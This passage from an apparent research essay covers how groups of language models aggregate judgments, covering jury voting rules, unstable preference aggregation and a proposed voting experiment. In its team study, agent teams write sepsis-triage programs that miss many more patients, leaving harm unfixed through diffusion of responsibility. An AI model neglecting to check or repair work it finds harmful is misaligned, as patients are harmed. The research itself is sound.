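- Union marks a step as faulty if any juror listed it.
- In consolidation, one model reads the solution and all the lists, then writes the verdict.
- In deliberation, the jurors argue, and a moderator that cannot see the problem or the solution decides who speaks and writes up the result.

Each verdict received a score out of 100 for catching faulty steps without flagging sound ones. With three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the best single juror scored 69.3, consolidation 80.3 and deliberation 82.3. Across six juries, majority voting scored about 9 to 26 points below the consensus reached by the other methods, because jurors seldom listed exactly the same step. Union beat deliberation in two of the six juries. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from pooling what the jurors found independently,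 and less from their deliberation.

Majority voting and union both satisfy independence, since each decides a step only from the jurors' verdicts on that step. Union reverses the veto rule, because one juror is enough for a "faulty" verdict. Consolidation and deliberation could also depend on other things, such as the reasons jurors give, so they might be examples of setwise dependence. The experiment does not settle this, because it measures accuracy one step at a time and because jurors who concede a point during deliberation have changed their minds.

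The results depend considerably on which model runs the procedure. When Wang and colleagues kept two juries of open-weight models fixed and changed only the moderator, the score varied by up to 3.7 points under deliberation and up to 6.4 points under consolidation. The larger effect under consolidation makes sense because the moderator then writes the verdict from its own reading of the solution, as an orchestrator with the last word would.

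Changing the rule for combining answers can change many of a panel's verdicts, even on a single question. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of three models judges whether the evidence for a claim conflicts. With majority voting, the panel recognised 77% of the conflicting cases. When one vote for "conflicting" was enough, it recognised 89%, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer fell from 78% to 67%. *DLawBench* (2026), which uses panels of three models to score legal advice, notes that scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 but a mean of 0.67. No member gave that mean as a score, but like other averages, it is not an irreducible judgment.

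### Division of labour

Models may also behave differently in a group because each has only part of the job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, all copies of the same model. In one task, both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this exercise if missed. The team's project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

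The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals could not both be met, so each program had to trade safety against cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the 95% goal would cost an average of $1,445 across the 100 test patients.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, which was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither a model's capability nor its teams' results on one task predicted how its teams would behave on the other.

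Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it would harm patients. Of the remedies the researchers tried, group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, did. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

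| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, estimated across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains when comparing runs in which agents were equally likely to test the program, notice harm and try to fix it. Little of the gain from the safety lead remains, so the lead seems to work mainly by making someone check. The gain from the document hardly changes, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead makes each coder more cautious.

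This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers did not assign the checking behaviour at random, and the model that labelled it had access to the outcome of each run. Its instructions required evidence from the transcripts, but a bad outcome might still have influenced the labels. The same behaviour explained the gap less well in the news task.

The experiment provides more evidence about procedure than about group goals. The team ended up with a balance between lives and money that perhaps none of its agents had chosen, just as the composite's 5% threshold implied a trade-off that none of its models made. But failing to check for missed patients is different from trying to save money. To test whether the team had savings as a goal, experimenters could lower the price of treatment and see whether the team treated more patients, or block one way of saving money and see whether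 the team looked for another. The safety lead moves the composite towards a design in which one component makes the final decision, so the composite's attitude to safety becomes easier to trace.

### Information spread across a group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl tested whether a group can contain information that its members do not have separately. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too high and all ten agents lower their numbers by 5, it will be 30 too low. The group does better if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs.

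One of Riedl's measures starts with how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next. It then subtracts the sum of how well each agent's number predicts the next round's error. A positive result means the group's total carries information beyond what the separate numbers provide.

Riedl found signs of such information under all three sets of instructions, but the agents coordinated differently under each. With plain instructions, their behaviour was linked over time but poorly aligned with the target. When each agent had a persona, the agents settled into distinct patterns. Their differences complemented one another in a way that helped with the task only when the prompt also told them to think about what others might do. Changing the prompts changed how the group worked, even though its members exchanged no messages.

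Riedl's measure is related to setwise dependence, but it concerns information spread across members rather than judgments on several propositions. Majority voting on one question can produce a positive score, even though the group's judgment depends only on the members' votes on that question. Suppose three models each vote yes or no at random, and the majority's answer carries over to the next round. The majority's answer then predicts the next one perfectly, which amounts to 1 bit of information. Taken separately, the votes provide only about 0.19 bits each, or 0.57 in total, so the score is about 0.43. Riedl's results also do not show an irreducible goal, because every agent was instructed to help reach the target.

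### Choices that change on a rerun

A group's goal should also be reasonably stable. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested whether models apply a stable rule when they combine other people's preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each recommended one of five options to two users who had rated all five. In one example from the study, two reasonable rules give different results.

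| Option | First user | Second user | Sum | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, and option D has the highest rating from whichever user likes the option less. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

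When Du told the three models which of the two rules to use, they gave the right answer in all 1,500 trials. But when Du left the rule open and ran the same prompt twice on 250 such conflicts, GPT's choice changed in 8% of cases, Qwen's in 10% and Claude's in 20%. When Du presented the options as restaurants but kept the ratings the same, GPT's choice differed from its original one in 15% of cases.

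GPT also favoured the highest sum in 96% of its recommendations on invented ratings but only 56% on real film ratings. This is weaker evidence of instability than the reruns, because a fixed compromise between the two rules could favour the sum more often on one set of ratings than on another. The reruns avoid this problem because they used identical prompts.

Du's models combined people's preferences, and an orchestrator does the same job when it combines other models' preferences. If the orchestration does not specify a rule, the composite may favour the highest total on one run and protect the least satisfied member on the next. An 8% rate of change does not rule out a goal, because an agent can fail occasionally and still have one. But the two rules disagree in these cases, so a change of choice often means a change in the composite's goal. Engineers can avoid this problem by specifying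 the rule.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared premise-based with conclusion-based voting among language models. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways for debating models to reach a decision, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared consensus, majority voting and confidence-weighted voting. All the methods in both studies combine the models' final answers.

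Two other methods take reasons into account. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) chooses an answer by examining the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merges matching steps from several models' reasoning and weights each step by how many lines of reasoning contain it. Its accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as that of voting and debate (69.0% to 70.3%). This method comes closest to voting on premises, but its counts are not votes for and against each step, because a model can omit a step without rejecting it.

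A direct test could use the patch agenda. Engineers would prepare patches with known faults, so they would know the right answers on P, Q and deployment. Each model would receive the company's policy and judge all three propositions before any discussion. The experimenters would store every judgment set, including any that broke the policy, and apply several aggregation rules to the same coherent profiles. They could then compare how often premise-based and conclusion-based voting gave the right answer, without querying the models again. They could repeat the test with a second agenda to check whether the results depended on this policy. Dietrich and List give a suitable one, in which majorities accept p and "if p then q" but reject q.

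The two voting rules disagree only when the discursive dilemma occurs. At the 3.5% rate estimated earlier from Kohli's error correlations, the experimenters would need about 5,700 patches to obtain 200 conflicts. They could use fewer patches by choosing ones on which models tend to disagree, but the results would no longer show how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

When code combines the votes, one can tell from the rule, without an experiment, whether the result depends on the premises. This is less clear when a model combines them. The experimenters could give that model the two profiles used earlier to illustrate setwise supervenience, in which the votes on deployment are the same but C's reason for opposing it differs. The model would see these judgments but not the patch, so it could not substitute its own opinion of the patch.

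If the model changed its decision between the two profiles more often than on identical reruns, its decisions would depend on the reasons as well as the votes. With 200 pairs and a 10% rate of change on reruns, chance would produce about 20 changes and rarely more than 30.

In a further stage, the models would discuss each patch before the group decided. Each would then give its judgments again in private.

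| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The decision matches the majority's new view on deployment | The discussion changed the members' minds, if their views were different before |
| The decision goes against the majority's new view and varies with the models' judgments on P and Q | The group's judgment depends on whole judgment sets |
| The decision goes against the majority's new view and often changes on reruns | The procedure is unstable |

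A control group whose members could not see one another's messages would show how much of any change came from discussion, as one did in Shao's study.

The experiment would provide evidence about group judgments but not about group goals. To look for a group goal, the experimenters would have to let the composite control releases in a test environment, then apply the causal and replacement tests described earlier.
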